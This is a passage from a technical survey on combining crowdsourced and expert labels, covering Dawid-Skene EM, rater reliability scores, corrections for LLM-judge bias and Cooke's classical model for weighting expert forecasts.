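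Correlated answers are common. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) assumes that radiologists' answers are independent but notes in a footnote that this does not hold in general, since almost all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raters with similar training. Correlation also affects how much to trust the model's confidence. Passonneau and Carpenter used up to 25 crowdworkers per item to label the meanings of words in sentences, and the model was highly certain of most labels, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Some of that certainty is surely justified, because many votes contain more information than a few, but any errors the workers shared would have inflated it.

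Differences in values cause a more serious failure than shared mistakes. Suppose 60 raters prefer detailed answers and 40 prefer concise ones. Half of the pairs contrast a correct response with an incorrect one, and each rater picks the correct response 90% of the time. The other half contrast a detailed response with a concise one, and each rater picks the style they prefer 90% of the time.

Starting from the majority vote, EM converges on labels that favor correct responses and detailed ones. The 60 raters have an estimated accuracy of 90%. The other 40 match the labels on 90% of the factual pairs but only 10% of the pairs about length, so their estimated accuracy is 50%. Their votes therefore get zero weight, even on the factual pairs, where they are as accurate as the other raters. Conditional independence fails here because their errors are concentrated on the length pairs. A second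 hidden variable for length would explain these errors, but the model has only one.

### Starting points and gold labels

EM can also fit the same votes with labels that favor correct responses and concise ones. Under these labels, the 40 are 90% accurate and the 60 are 50% accurate. The fit is worse because it leaves more people's choices unexplained, but it is a local maximum, so EM will stay there if it starts nearby. Twenty gold labels, half of them about length, are enough to start it there if they come from an expert who likes concise answers. On those twenty pairs, the 40 will look highly accurate and the 60 no better than chance, and the next E-step will apply these accuracy estimates to every other pair.

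Trying several random starts and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood would favor the larger camp in this example. Raykar and colleagues say that multiple restarts can help with local maxima, but they start from the majority vote, which also favors the larger camp when there is one.

Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, observed the effect of bad starting values in real data. They asked 402 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, to count the objects in four images. One image showed 65 small drawings of people. Most workers tried to count them, but a few answered zero, presumably because drawings are not human. When Tian and Zhu started an earlier crowdsourcing model from random values, it usually gave 65 as the answer, but from some starts it gave zero because it had rated the workers who answered zero as the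 reliable ones. This also changed its estimate for an unrelated picture of 27 apples from 26 to about 24.

Developers often use gold labels to decide in advance which raters to trust. *VGGSounder* (2025), an audio-visual dataset, fixed the true labels of its gold items throughout EM and took each crowdworker's starting confusion matrix from errors on those items. In-house experts had no crowd history, so it gave each of them a prior worth 50 correct answers. An expert who then agreed with the estimated labels on only 10 of 20 items would still have an estimated accuracy of about 86% (60 out of 70). This prior is reasonable if the experts are in fact more accurate, but if they are not, correcting the estimate from votes alone would take many items.

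### Variants that change what reliability means

The simplest variants give each rater a single number. In the one-coin model, a rater gives the correct label with probability p and otherwise picks one of the wrong labels at random. The spammer-hammer model allows only two kinds of raters, those who always answer correctly and those who answer at random. With K possible labels, a full confusion matrix has K² entries per rater, so a single number is much easier to estimate from little data. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) uses the one-coin model and takes the accuracies from a small set of expert labels, as in the gold-question rule from the previous section.

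For pairwise comparisons in random order, the one-coin model loses little compared with the full Dawid-Skene model unless raters favor the first or second position. It gives each rater a single probability of being right, so a rater who spots factual errors well but judges tone badly gets an average of the two. The full model also averages over these skills, because its confusion matrix depends on the true label but not on the kind of item.

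#### Item difficulty

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added the difficulty of each item. In their model, GLAD, the probability that rater i labels item j correctly is

P(correct) = σ(α_i · β_j),

where α_i is the rater's ability and β_j, which is always positive, is higher for easier items. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time when β is 1.5 but only 55% of the time when β is 0.1. Dissent on a hard item therefore does little harm to a rater's score, while a mistake on an easy item does a lot. Ability can also be negative, in which case GLAD reverses the rater's votes.

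To test whether modeling difficulty helps, Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters labeling 500 easy and 500 hard images. GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper reports 25 good raters for every bad one, but a majority of such raters would almost never be wrong. The error rates would make sense if the ratio were reversed, with two good raters and 48 bad ones. In a test with real workers, GLAD matched two certified experts on 125 of 160 photographs of genuine and polite smiles, and majority vote matched them on 115.

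The researchers also reported that GLAD's starting point barely affected its accuracy, which had a standard deviation of only 0.024 percentage points over 50 random starts. But every start gave all raters an ability of zero or more, and the data came from a simulation in which most raters were competent, so the experiment never tested a start that treated the wrong group as experts.

GLAD will tend to classify a pair that divides people by taste as a difficult one. This penalizes minority raters less than counting their votes as ordinary errors would, but it still misdescribes the pair. For example, raters may disagree about whether a formal greeting is better than a casual one, even though none of them finds the choice hard. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing*, criticize quality-control methods for considering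 only difficulty when subjectivity also makes answers vary. GLAD also cannot represent a question that misleads most competent people, because β is positive and a rater with positive ability is therefore always more likely to be right than wrong.

#### Training a classifier at the same time

Raykar and colleagues wanted software that detects cancer in medical images, with radiologists' opinions as training data. They gave each radiologist two numbers: sensitivity, the chance of calling a malignant region malignant, and specificity, the chance of calling a benign region benign. They also trained a classifier on measured features of the images inside the same EM loop. In the E-step, its prediction for an image replaces the overall class frequency. The log-odds that a region is malignant are then the classifier's score, plus a constant, plus the sum of the radiologists' votes (1 or 0), each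 multiplied by

log(sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity)) + log(specificity/(1 − specificity)).

The classifier in effect acts as another rater, so a radiologist's estimated reliability now depends on agreement with both colleagues and the patterns the classifier can learn from the features. This helps when the features are informative. One test used biopsy results for 2,115 regions in mammograms and five simulated radiologists, two good and three poor. The area under the ROC curve (a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.913 for the joint method, 0.882 for a classifier trained on majority labels, and 0.915 for one trained on the biopsy results. In a separate comparison, the joint method scored 0.905, while estimating the labels first and then training the classifier scored 0.884.

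The disadvantage, which Dutta and colleagues' method shares, is that the model gives no support to a radiologist who notices something it cannot detect.

#### Priors on the raters

As Pullin and colleagues point out, EM often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1. Such extremes are seldom believable, and they can let one rater override all the others. Without smoothing, P's accuracy would be 8 out of 8 when EM starts from the majority vote. A perfect rater's log-odds are infinite, so P alone would decide every comparison.

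Bayesian versions of the model prevent this by giving each rater a prior, which works roughly like a set of imaginary earlier answers. The default in Pullin and colleagues' software is equivalent to eight answers at 60% accuracy. It would put P at 0.80 instead of 0.90, and it also makes the mirror-image solution, in which most raters are usually wrong, less likely. The assumption that raters are usually right comes from the prior rather than the votes. Raykar and colleagues suggest using priors to trust a particular expert more than others, so a prior can also build the developer's opinion of individual raters into their scores.

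Hierarchical versions learn the prior from the whole group of raters. A rater with few labels gets a score close to the average rater's, and the score moves away from the average as evidence accumulates. A rater's estimated reliability therefore depends partly on the other raters, which is sensible for a newcomer with five labels but could be unfair to one who is unusually good. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) compared six models on four datasets, and according to Pullin and colleagues, the hierarchical one generally predicted better than the original Dawid-Skene model.

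#### More than one right answer

Some models allow for disagreements in which no one is wrong. Tian and Zhu argue that a single gold standard underrates workers who hold a reasonable minority view. Their model groups the answers to each task into clusters, or schools of thought, and assumes that the expected size of a worker's cluster is the worker's reliability times the task's clarity. Workers who share a view with others end up in larger clusters than workers who answer at random, whose clusters are tiny.

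This separates a coherent minority from spam, but it gives the minority lower reliability than the majority. If a crowd splits 60 to 40 in the same way on every task, members of the smaller group get two thirds of the reliability of the others. The method also needs questions with many possible answers, because with only two options, people who guess at random form large clusters too. Tian and Zhu dealt with this by combining 12 yes-or-no judgments into one task, and a developer with preference data would have to combine comparisons similarly.

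Ibrahim and colleagues describe another approach, which adds a layer between the true answer and the raters. These models sort raters into groups whose answers are correlated. Each group has a hidden opinion, linked to the true answer by the group's own confusion matrix, and its members report that opinion with errors. Three people who learned the same rule of thumb then count for little more than one. In a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, such methods were more accurate than versions that ignored the groups. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that models with subpopulations of raters still assume each item has a true class. They can correct for a group's size, but they must also estimate which group is closer to the truth.

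### What the votes can determine

A model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values fits an unlimited amount of data. Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data gives a first idea of when this is possible. Two raters who choose between two labels can produce four combinations of answers, with three independent frequencies. The Dawid-Skene model then has five unknowns: one class frequency and two error rates per rater. Many solutions therefore fit perfectly. With three raters, there are eight combinations, seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

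In general, three raters are enough to estimate their error rates if they label many of the same items and none of their confusion matrices is degenerate, as a spammer's is. Even then, the data don't show which estimated class corresponds to which label. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that matching them requires an extra assumption, such as that each rater is right more often than not. For the one-coin model, it is enough to know that one particular rater does better than chance.

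Reliable statistics on three raters at once require many items that all three have labeled, which crowdsourced datasets seldom contain. In *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) proved that statistics on pairs of raters can suffice if, for each label, at least one rater almost never uses it wrongly, even if nobody knows who that rater is. They suggest assigning items so that every pair of raters shares some, because a well-trained rater can then help to identify everyone else's error rates.

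*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to the labels of only two AI classifiers. Two sets of labels cannot determine the model without further assumptions, so the result also had to depend on the 400 human labels that supplied the starting values and on priors that favored accurate classifiers.

All of these guarantees assume that the model is correct. If it is, and the error rates are known, the chance of a wrong label falls exponentially as raters are added. EM may not find the right solution even when the model is identifiable. Researchers have proved that EM's estimates move closer to the true confusion matrices if it starts close enough to them, so some methods first compute a rough solution from the agreement statistics and use it as EM's starting point.

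### Comparisons with majority voting

Ibrahim and colleagues compiled error rates on three Mechanical Turk datasets: TREC, from a text retrieval competition; Bluebird, with 108 pictures of birds; and RTE, where workers judged whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | TREC | Bluebird | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.9% | 21.3% | 10.3% |
| Dawid-Skene with EM | 30.0% | 12.0% | 7.3% |
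| Dawid-Skene, EM started from pairwise statistics | 29.8% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| Minimax entropy (includes item difficulty) | 30.9% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Spectral method for the one-coin model | 43.0% | 27.8% | 49.1% |

Plain Dawid-Skene beats the majority vote on all three datasets. The more elaborate methods add little to it except on Bluebird, and even there, including difficulty gets only four more pictures right. The one-coin method in the last row did about as well as a coin flip on RTE. Its fitting algorithm was designed for data in which every rater labels every item, but 94% of the possible labels in RTE are missing.

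Dawid-Skene's advantage over majority voting depends on how the raters err. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of twelve raters. When none of them was adversarial, Dawid-Skene labeled 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more items correctly than majority voting. When the raters' error rates depended on the true label, the advantage grew to 8.7–10.8 points, because full confusion matrices, unlike vote counts, can represent such errors. For part-of-speech tagging, where each word's tag depends on the neighboring words, Ibrahim and colleagues list an F1 score of 0.22 for both methods.

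Each of these tests asks questions with verifiable answers, such as which species a bird belongs to or whether a lesion is malignant, which a biopsy can show. The tests show that Dawid-Skene is good at recovering facts from raters with uneven skill, so it is a sensible choice for comparisons that depend on factual errors. They provide no evidence about pairs that differ only in length or tone.

Preferences also come in degrees, but the Dawid-Skene model has only separate classes. It gives a narrow preference and an overwhelming one the same true label, so a rater who misses the narrow one loses as much credit as a rater who misses the obvious one. *AGORA* (2026), a study of how to combine scores from AI judges, instead treats the quality of a response as continuous. Under that assumption, the class model is wrong, and the parameter values with the highest likelihood are generally not the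 ones that score responses most accurately.

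## Turning a confusion matrix into one reliability score

A developer who wants to drop, pay or weight raters has to reduce each rater's confusion matrix to a single number. There are several reasonable ways to do this, so people may rank the raters differently even when they accept the same matrices, whether those come from the Dawid-Skene model or from gold questions.

Suppose three raters mark responses one at a time as acceptable or harmful, and 90% of the responses are acceptable. U rarely calls a response harmful, V readily does, and W has mixed up the two buttons.

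| | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on acceptable responses | 98% | 85% | 5% |
| Correct on harmful responses | 30% | 90% | 5% |
| Overall accuracy | **0.912** | 0.855 | 0.05 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.64 | **0.875** | 0.05 |
| Squared score | 0.08 | 0.56 | **0.81** |

Overall accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, so it weights the two rates by how common each true label is. For U it is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.912. Balanced accuracy is the average of the matrix's diagonal, which for U is (0.98 + 0.30)/2 = 0.64. RGPO, a recent preference-learning method, scores raters by balanced accuracy. The squared score adds the two rates, subtracts 1 and squares the result. W ranks first on this score because a developer who knows that W's labels are nearly always wrong can reverse them, making 95% of them right.

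### How common each label is

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of responses as well as on the rater. The next table keeps the error rates of U and V fixed and adds a rater who marks everything acceptable without reading it.

| Share of harmful responses | Overall accuracy of U | Overall accuracy of V | Marks everything acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.966 | 0.851 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.912 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
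| 30% | 0.776 | 0.865 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.875 | 0.50 |

U and V are equally accurate when just under 18% of the responses are harmful. Below that share U is more accurate, and above it V is. A developer who adds harmful examples to a test because a random sample contains too few can therefore reverse the ranking, although no rater has changed. With 10% harmful responses, the rater who reads nothing is more accurate than V, and below about 6% that rater is more accurate than U as well. In every row, balanced accuracy is 0.64 for U, 0.875 for V and 0.5 for the rater who reads nothing.

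*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Meta in which overall accuracy and balanced accuracy favored different judges, the paper's term for the people or AI models that label responses. Of the 1,000 test responses, 8.3% broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the other responses. The second caught 57% and correctly passed 92%. The second judge had higher overall accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

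They also simulated 100,000 situations in which a developer picks one of three judges to rank five AI models by how often each model breaks a rule. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best choice 75% of the time, and the judge with the highest overall accuracy 68% of the time. Choosing by overall accuracy damaged the ranking more than twice as much when violations were very rare in the test set as when the set was roughly balanced. The simulation drew the judges' error rates uniformly at random, which made many judges worse than chance, so the exact margins may not hold for real judges.

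Balanced accuracy needs more data when one label is rare. If V labels 50 responses, only about five are harmful, and each of those counts nine times as much as an acceptable one. With five responses, the estimate of V's 90% accuracy on harmful responses has a standard error of 13 percentage points. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) reports the same problem in simulations. When one label was rare, a simple majority vote seemed to work better than methods that estimate each rater's error rates.

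When pairwise comparisons are in random order, the first response is better about half the time, so overall and balanced accuracy are nearly equal. Collot and colleagues note that overall accuracy is suitable in this case. The choice between the two measures matters for flags on single responses. It also matters if a developer sorts comparisons by the kind of response that should win, such as whether the better response is a refusal, since refusals may be right in only a small share of cases.

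### What each error costs

Neither accuracy measure takes into account that some errors do more harm than others. Expected cost multiplies how often each error occurs by how bad it is and adds up the results. If a missed harm costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, the cost per response is

U: 0.9 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.70 × 10 = 0.718

V: 0.9 × 0.15 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.235.

W's loss is 1.805. U has a lower loss than V only if a missed harm is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm, so a developer can often choose between them knowing only roughly how much worse a missed harm is.

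Both kinds of accuracy are special cases of this calculation. Ranking raters by overall accuracy is the same as ranking them by expected loss when all errors are equally bad. Ranking them by balanced accuracy assumes that an error is worse the rarer the true label is. If 10% of responses are harmful, a missed harm counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and if 2% are, it counts as 49 times as bad. A developer who picks balanced accuracy to avoid deciding how bad each error is has therefore still adopted a specific ratio, which changes with the mix of responses.

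### Correctable bias and irrecoverable error

W scores badly on all of these measures except the squared score, yet W's labels contain more information than anyone else's. Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010), in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, argued that existing methods misjudged workers because they did not separate biases, which a developer can undo, from unrecoverable errors.

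*Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) illustrates the problem with workers who sort websites for advertisers into G (general audience), P (parental guidance), R (restricted) and X (pornographic). In the example, 85% of the sites are G and 5% are in each of the other categories. A worker who marks every site G is wrong only 15% of the time. The chief executive of AdSafe Media, which helped with the work, marks 80% of the G sites P and all of the P sites R, and so is wrong 73% of the time.

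The executive's labels are nevertheless easy to decode. A site the executive marks G or P is certainly G, and one marked X is certainly X. Only an R is ambiguous, because the site is equally likely to be P or R. By contrast, a G from the worker who marks everything G adds no information beyond the label frequencies.

Ipeirotis and colleagues turned this into a score. For each label a worker gives, Bayes' rule converts it into a "soft label", the probability p_c of each true category c. The expected cost of a soft label is

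Σ_c Σ_k cost(c, k) · p_c · p_k,

where cost(c, k) is the cost of mistaking category c for k. It is zero when one category has all the probability and high when the probability is spread out. The quality score compares a worker's average cost with a spammer's:

quality = 1 − cost(worker)/cost(spammer).

If every mistake costs 1, an R from the executive has an expected cost of 0.5 and every other label has an expected cost of 0. The executive marks 10% of the sites R, so the average cost per label is 0.05. A spammer's soft label equals the category frequencies and has an expected cost of 0.27. The executive's quality score is therefore 0.81, despite an error rate of 73%.

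For U, V and W, the quality scores with equal costs are 0.15, 0.29 and 0.61. Mutual information, a more direct measure of informativeness, gives the same order. It is the average number of bits by which a rater's label reduces uncertainty about the true label. Before anyone has rated a response, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits. A label from U reduces it by 0.06 bits on average, one from V by 0.17 and one from W by 0.30.

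### The spammer score

Raykar and Yu started from a definition of the worst possible rater. A spammer's labels do not depend on the truth, which is why such a rater's votes cancel out in the Dawid-Skene model. With two labels, a spammer's two rates add up to 1: someone who flips a coin has rates of 0.5 and 0.5, and someone who marks everything acceptable has 1 and 0. The spammer score is the squared score from the first table,

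S = (α + β − 1)²,

where α and β are the rates for the two labels. It is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a rater who is always right or always wrong, so despite its name a high score is good.

With C labels, a spammer's confusion matrix has identical rows, and the score measures how far apart the rows are:

S = 1/(C(C − 1)) · Σ_(c<c′) Σ_k (θ(c, k) − θ(c′, k))²,

where θ(c, k) is the chance that the rater answers k when the truth is c. The chief executive scores 0.75. The rows for P and R are identical, which lowers the score, but the other rows barely overlap.

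In *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks* (2011), Raykar and Yu tested the spammer score on 500 simulated items labeled by ten good raters, ten spammers and ten "malicious" raters who mostly gave the wrong label. The spammer score ranked the spammers last, while accuracy ranked the malicious raters last. The quality score of Ipeirotis and colleagues gave almost the same ranking as the spammer score. On the Bluebird pictures from the previous section, which 39 workers sorted into two species, one worker ranked at the bottom by accuracy but in the middle by spammer score. That worker had usually swapped the species, perhaps by confusing their names.

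Squaring can inflate a rater's score when the rater has few labels. A coin-flipper who labels five harmful and 45 acceptable responses will get an average score of about 0.06 by chance, not far below U's true score of 0.08. Raykar and Yu dealt with this by recomputing each score on 100 resampled versions of the data and ranking raters by the lower end of the resulting 95% interval, but this also gives a good rater with few labels a low rank.

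Squaring α + β − 1 also hides the Dawid-Skene model's mirror-image problem. Reversing every true label changes the expression's sign but not its square, so the raters' scores look normal even when the model counts every vote in the wrong direction.

In the 2012 paper, Raykar and Yu built the score into the estimation. Their algorithm, SpEM, gives each rater a prior centered on α + β = 1, learns from the data how strongly to pull that rater toward it, and drops any rater it pulls too strongly. In simulations with five good raters, up to 100 spammers and only 100 items, SpEM found almost 90% of the spammers, while ordinary EM with a cutoff on the estimated rates found about 40%. The final labels improved much less. On four real datasets with known answers, SpEM's accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary EM's, presumably because EM already gives near-spammers almost no weight. SpEM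 mainly helps developers stop paying people whose labels add nothing.

### Correcting the labels or using them as they stand

A high squared score is useful only if the developer corrects the labels. If a developer uses the squared scores as weights in a vote but leaves the labels uncorrected, W's weight of 0.81 exceeds U and V's combined 0.64, so the result always matches W's label and is wrong 95% of the time. The same would happen with weights on a training loss, because a positive weight cannot reverse a label. A developer who uses uncorrected labels should rank raters by expected cost, or by overall accuracy if all errors are equally bad and the test has the same mix of responses as the real task.

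If the developer instead applies Bayes' rule to each rater's matrix, W becomes the best choice. When a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm, reversing W's labels reduces the loss per response from 1.805 to 0.095, well below V's 0.235. Correction does not help U or V on its own. When V marks a response harmful, the chance that it is harmful is 40%, because acceptable responses are much more common. If false alarms and missed harms are equally bad, the developer should still treat that response as acceptable. V's labels become useful when combined with others. If a second, independent rater like V also marks the response harmful, the chance rises to 80%.

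Some developers only want to know what share of a model's responses is harmful. Suppose 5% of one model's responses are harmful and 15% of another's. Counting labels as they stand, U would find a difference of 2.8 percentage points, V 7.5, and W 9 in the wrong direction. The true difference shrinks by a factor of α + β − 1, known as Youden's J, which is why Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for such comparisons. (Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the two rank raters identically.)

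This argument leaves out sampling noise. A judge who flags fewer responses produces steadier counts, which can make up for a lower J. On Meta's test, the two judges have nearly the same quality score, about 0.18 with equal costs. In a second case, with 20% violations, one judge caught 25% of them. The other caught 20% but never raised a false alarm. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for the first judge (0.61 against 0.60), while the quality score is higher for the second (0.17 against 0.12). With very large samples, the noise hardly matters, and either judge would order the models correctly.

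*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that removes the bias from such counts:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

V marks 22.5% of responses harmful, and the formula corrects this to (0.225 + 0.85 − 1)/0.75 = 0.10, the true share. The denominator is again J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies noise. The quality score with equal costs measures how much precision is lost. If the error rates are known exactly, 100 corrected labels from U estimate the share as precisely as about 15 error-free labels, 100 from V as precisely as about 29, and 100 from W as precisely as about 61.

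All corrections assume that a rater's error pattern is stable. If W notices the mistake and starts pressing the right buttons, reversing the labels will make nearly all of them wrong until the matrix reflects the change. Collot and colleagues add that error rates can differ between the models being compared, for instance when an AI judge favors responses from related models.

Correction also assumes that all raters are judging against the same truth. In the previous section's example, 60 raters preferred detailed answers and 40 preferred concise ones. If the true label is "the detailed answer is better" and the score covers only the pairs about length, the first group is right 90% of the time and the second 10%, so both have a squared score of 0.64. But the 40 raters prefer concise answers and have not mixed up the buttons, so correcting their bias would count every vote for a concise answer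 as a vote for a detailed one.

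## Expert weighting and the choice of scoring rule

Researchers who pool expert forecasts have long weighted experts by their track records. Unlike preference data, forecasts can usually be checked against an eventual outcome. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives the example of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a five-year forecasting tournament after picking a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people based on their results. Forecasters also state how confident they are, so a rule for scoring their accuracy must specify how heavily to penalize confident errors.

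### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed the classical model at Delft University of Technology for questions that nobody can answer by measurement, such as how a volcano will behave or how toxic a substance is to humans. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) explains how it works.

The analyst first asks each expert questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. These seed questions serve the same purpose as gold questions. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, used them to weight eight steel experts, and suggest questions such as what fraction of US pig iron was consumed in Indiana in a given period. Seed questions should come from the experts' own field, because scores on general-knowledge questions do not predict how well experts answer questions in their field.

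Experts answer with three numbers. They think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The numbers divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

The calibration score measures how well these probabilities match the results. If there are N seed questions, and a share s_k of the true values falls in interval k, which has the stated probability p_k, then

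T = 2N Σ_k s_k ln(s_k/p_k), and calibration = P(χ² ≥ T),

where χ² is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is a p-value, the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities are all correct would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating experts as statistical hypotheses. With 20 seed questions, the scores look like this:

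| True values in the four intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 |

An expert whose 90% ranges miss eight true values gets about a hundredth of the score of an expert whose ranges miss four. An expert whose ranges never miss also loses points, because the ranges are probably too wide. The score does not depend on how far outside a range the true value falls.

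The information score measures how narrow the ranges are. For each question, the analyst takes an interval that covers every expert's numbers and the true value, and extends it by about 10% on each side. If r_k is the width of an expert's interval k as a fraction of this total, the score is the average over the seed questions of

Σ_k p_k ln(p_k/r_k).

When the total range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets an information score of 1.15, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 gets 0.23. The true answers barely affect this score, so experts can raise it by narrowing their ranges, at the risk of ruining their calibration.

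An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score if the calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. The pooled forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. To set the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as though it were another expert, and keeps the value that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information.

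In one of Cooke and Goossens's cases, an investment firm wanted forecasts of rents for its own properties. The 16 seed questions were about office rents in large Dutch cities.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight without a cut-off | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager 1 | 0.330 | 0.857 | 0.283 | 66% | 100% |
| Portfolio manager 2 | 0.147 | 0.955 | 0.141 | 33% | 0 |
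| Portfolio manager 3 | 0.020 | 0.156 | 0.003 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Risk analyst 1 | 0.00006 | 1.536 | 0.0001 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Risk analyst 2 | 0.004 | 0.613 | 0.003 | 0.6% | 0 |

The highest calibration score is more than 5,000 times the lowest, while the information scores differ by a factor of ten, so calibration almost entirely determines the experts' weights. Risk analyst 1 gave the narrowest ranges but got no benefit from them.

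A pool of managers 1 and 3 would have scored higher than manager 1 alone. The model rules out this pool because it gives no weight to manager 2, who is better calibrated than manager 3. Cooke imposed this restriction so that, over a large number of questions, experts maximize their expected weight by stating what they believe.

Even here, a different accuracy rule would have changed which pool ranked higher. An equally weighted pool of the five had a calibration score of only 0.056, mainly because just four of the 16 true rents were above its medians. But its medians were slightly closer to the true rents than the weighted pool's were.

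### Do the weights improve forecasts?

Cooke and Goossens compared weighted pools, equally weighted pools and the best single expert in 45 panels with 521 experts in total. They scored each by the product of its calibration and information. The weighted pool scored higher than both alternatives in 27 panels. In another 15, the best expert received all the weight, so the weighted pool was identical to that expert. The equally weighted pool scored highest in one panel and the best expert in two.

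However, the analysts compared the pools on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights. They also judged the pools by the formula that had determined the weights and the cut-off, which favored the weighted pool.

Robert Clemen tested for the first of these problems in 2008 by removing one seed question at a time, recomputing the weights from the others and predicting the missing answer. According to Colson and Cooke, the recomputed weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies Clemen examined, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later applied the method to 40 studies and found no significant difference either.

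Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time biases the test against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight, and the pool correctly says 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favor the first expert by four to one, and the pool's probability for tails falls to 32%. The test then scores this pool on the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the probability for heads to 32%, so the pool always underestimates the result it is scored on. Over ten tosses, pools built this way give the results about a hundredth of the likelihood that the full pool gives them.

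They instead split the seed questions from 33 studies conducted after 2006 into training and test sets in every possible way. When they trained on 80% of the questions, weighting had the higher average product on the test questions in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be 0.001. In one study, on San Diego, weighting lost at every training set size.

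This addresses the complaint about reused questions but not the one about the formula. On the test questions, the weighted pools scored about 25% lower than the equally weighted pools on calibration but about twice as high on information. The weighted pools come out ahead overall because the formula multiplies the two scores. Someone who wants reliable ranges, even if they are wide, could read the same results as a case for equal weights.

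However, an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues compared the pools using a different measure from the formula that set the weights. The weighted pool's median was closer to the true value than the equally weighted pool's in 74% of 75 million test predictions. Those 75 million predictions are weaker evidence than they sound, because they reuse the same few hundred questions in different splits.

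### Seed questions that share a cause

The p-value in the calibration score is correct only if the seed questions are independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examines what happens when they are not. In one published study, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions. If violence rose everywhere that year for an unforeseeable reason, even an expert with sensible ranges would have been too low on most of the eight, and the calibration score would treat those errors as independent.

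In simulations with independent questions, roughly 5% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, as expected. (This is the usual threshold for a statistical test, but the cut-off for the weights can be higher or lower.) When neighboring questions were strongly correlated, the share was 14% with ten questions, 39% with 30 and 68% with 100. Adding questions makes the problem worse because the test treats every one as new evidence. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them provides more information than about 15 independent ones.

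Real experts score below 0.05 even more often, as 75.1% of 453 experts did across 45 published studies. Most were probably overconfident, but the figure drops to 52.5% if the seed questions contained only half as much information as their number suggests. In three studies Calleo examined more closely, 18 to 21 questions held about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates depend on assumptions about how far a shared cause reaches. The data cannot settle this, because a surprise that affects every question looks the same as a bias all the experts share.

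When calibration scores are low, very few experts receive most of the weight. In simulated panels of eight, the cut-off left an effective number of 1.2 to 1.5 experts. The effective number is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, so it is eight if all weights are equal. In a real study of oil markets and economic growth, one of six experts received all the weight despite a calibration score of only 0.011, because the other five scored below 0.001.

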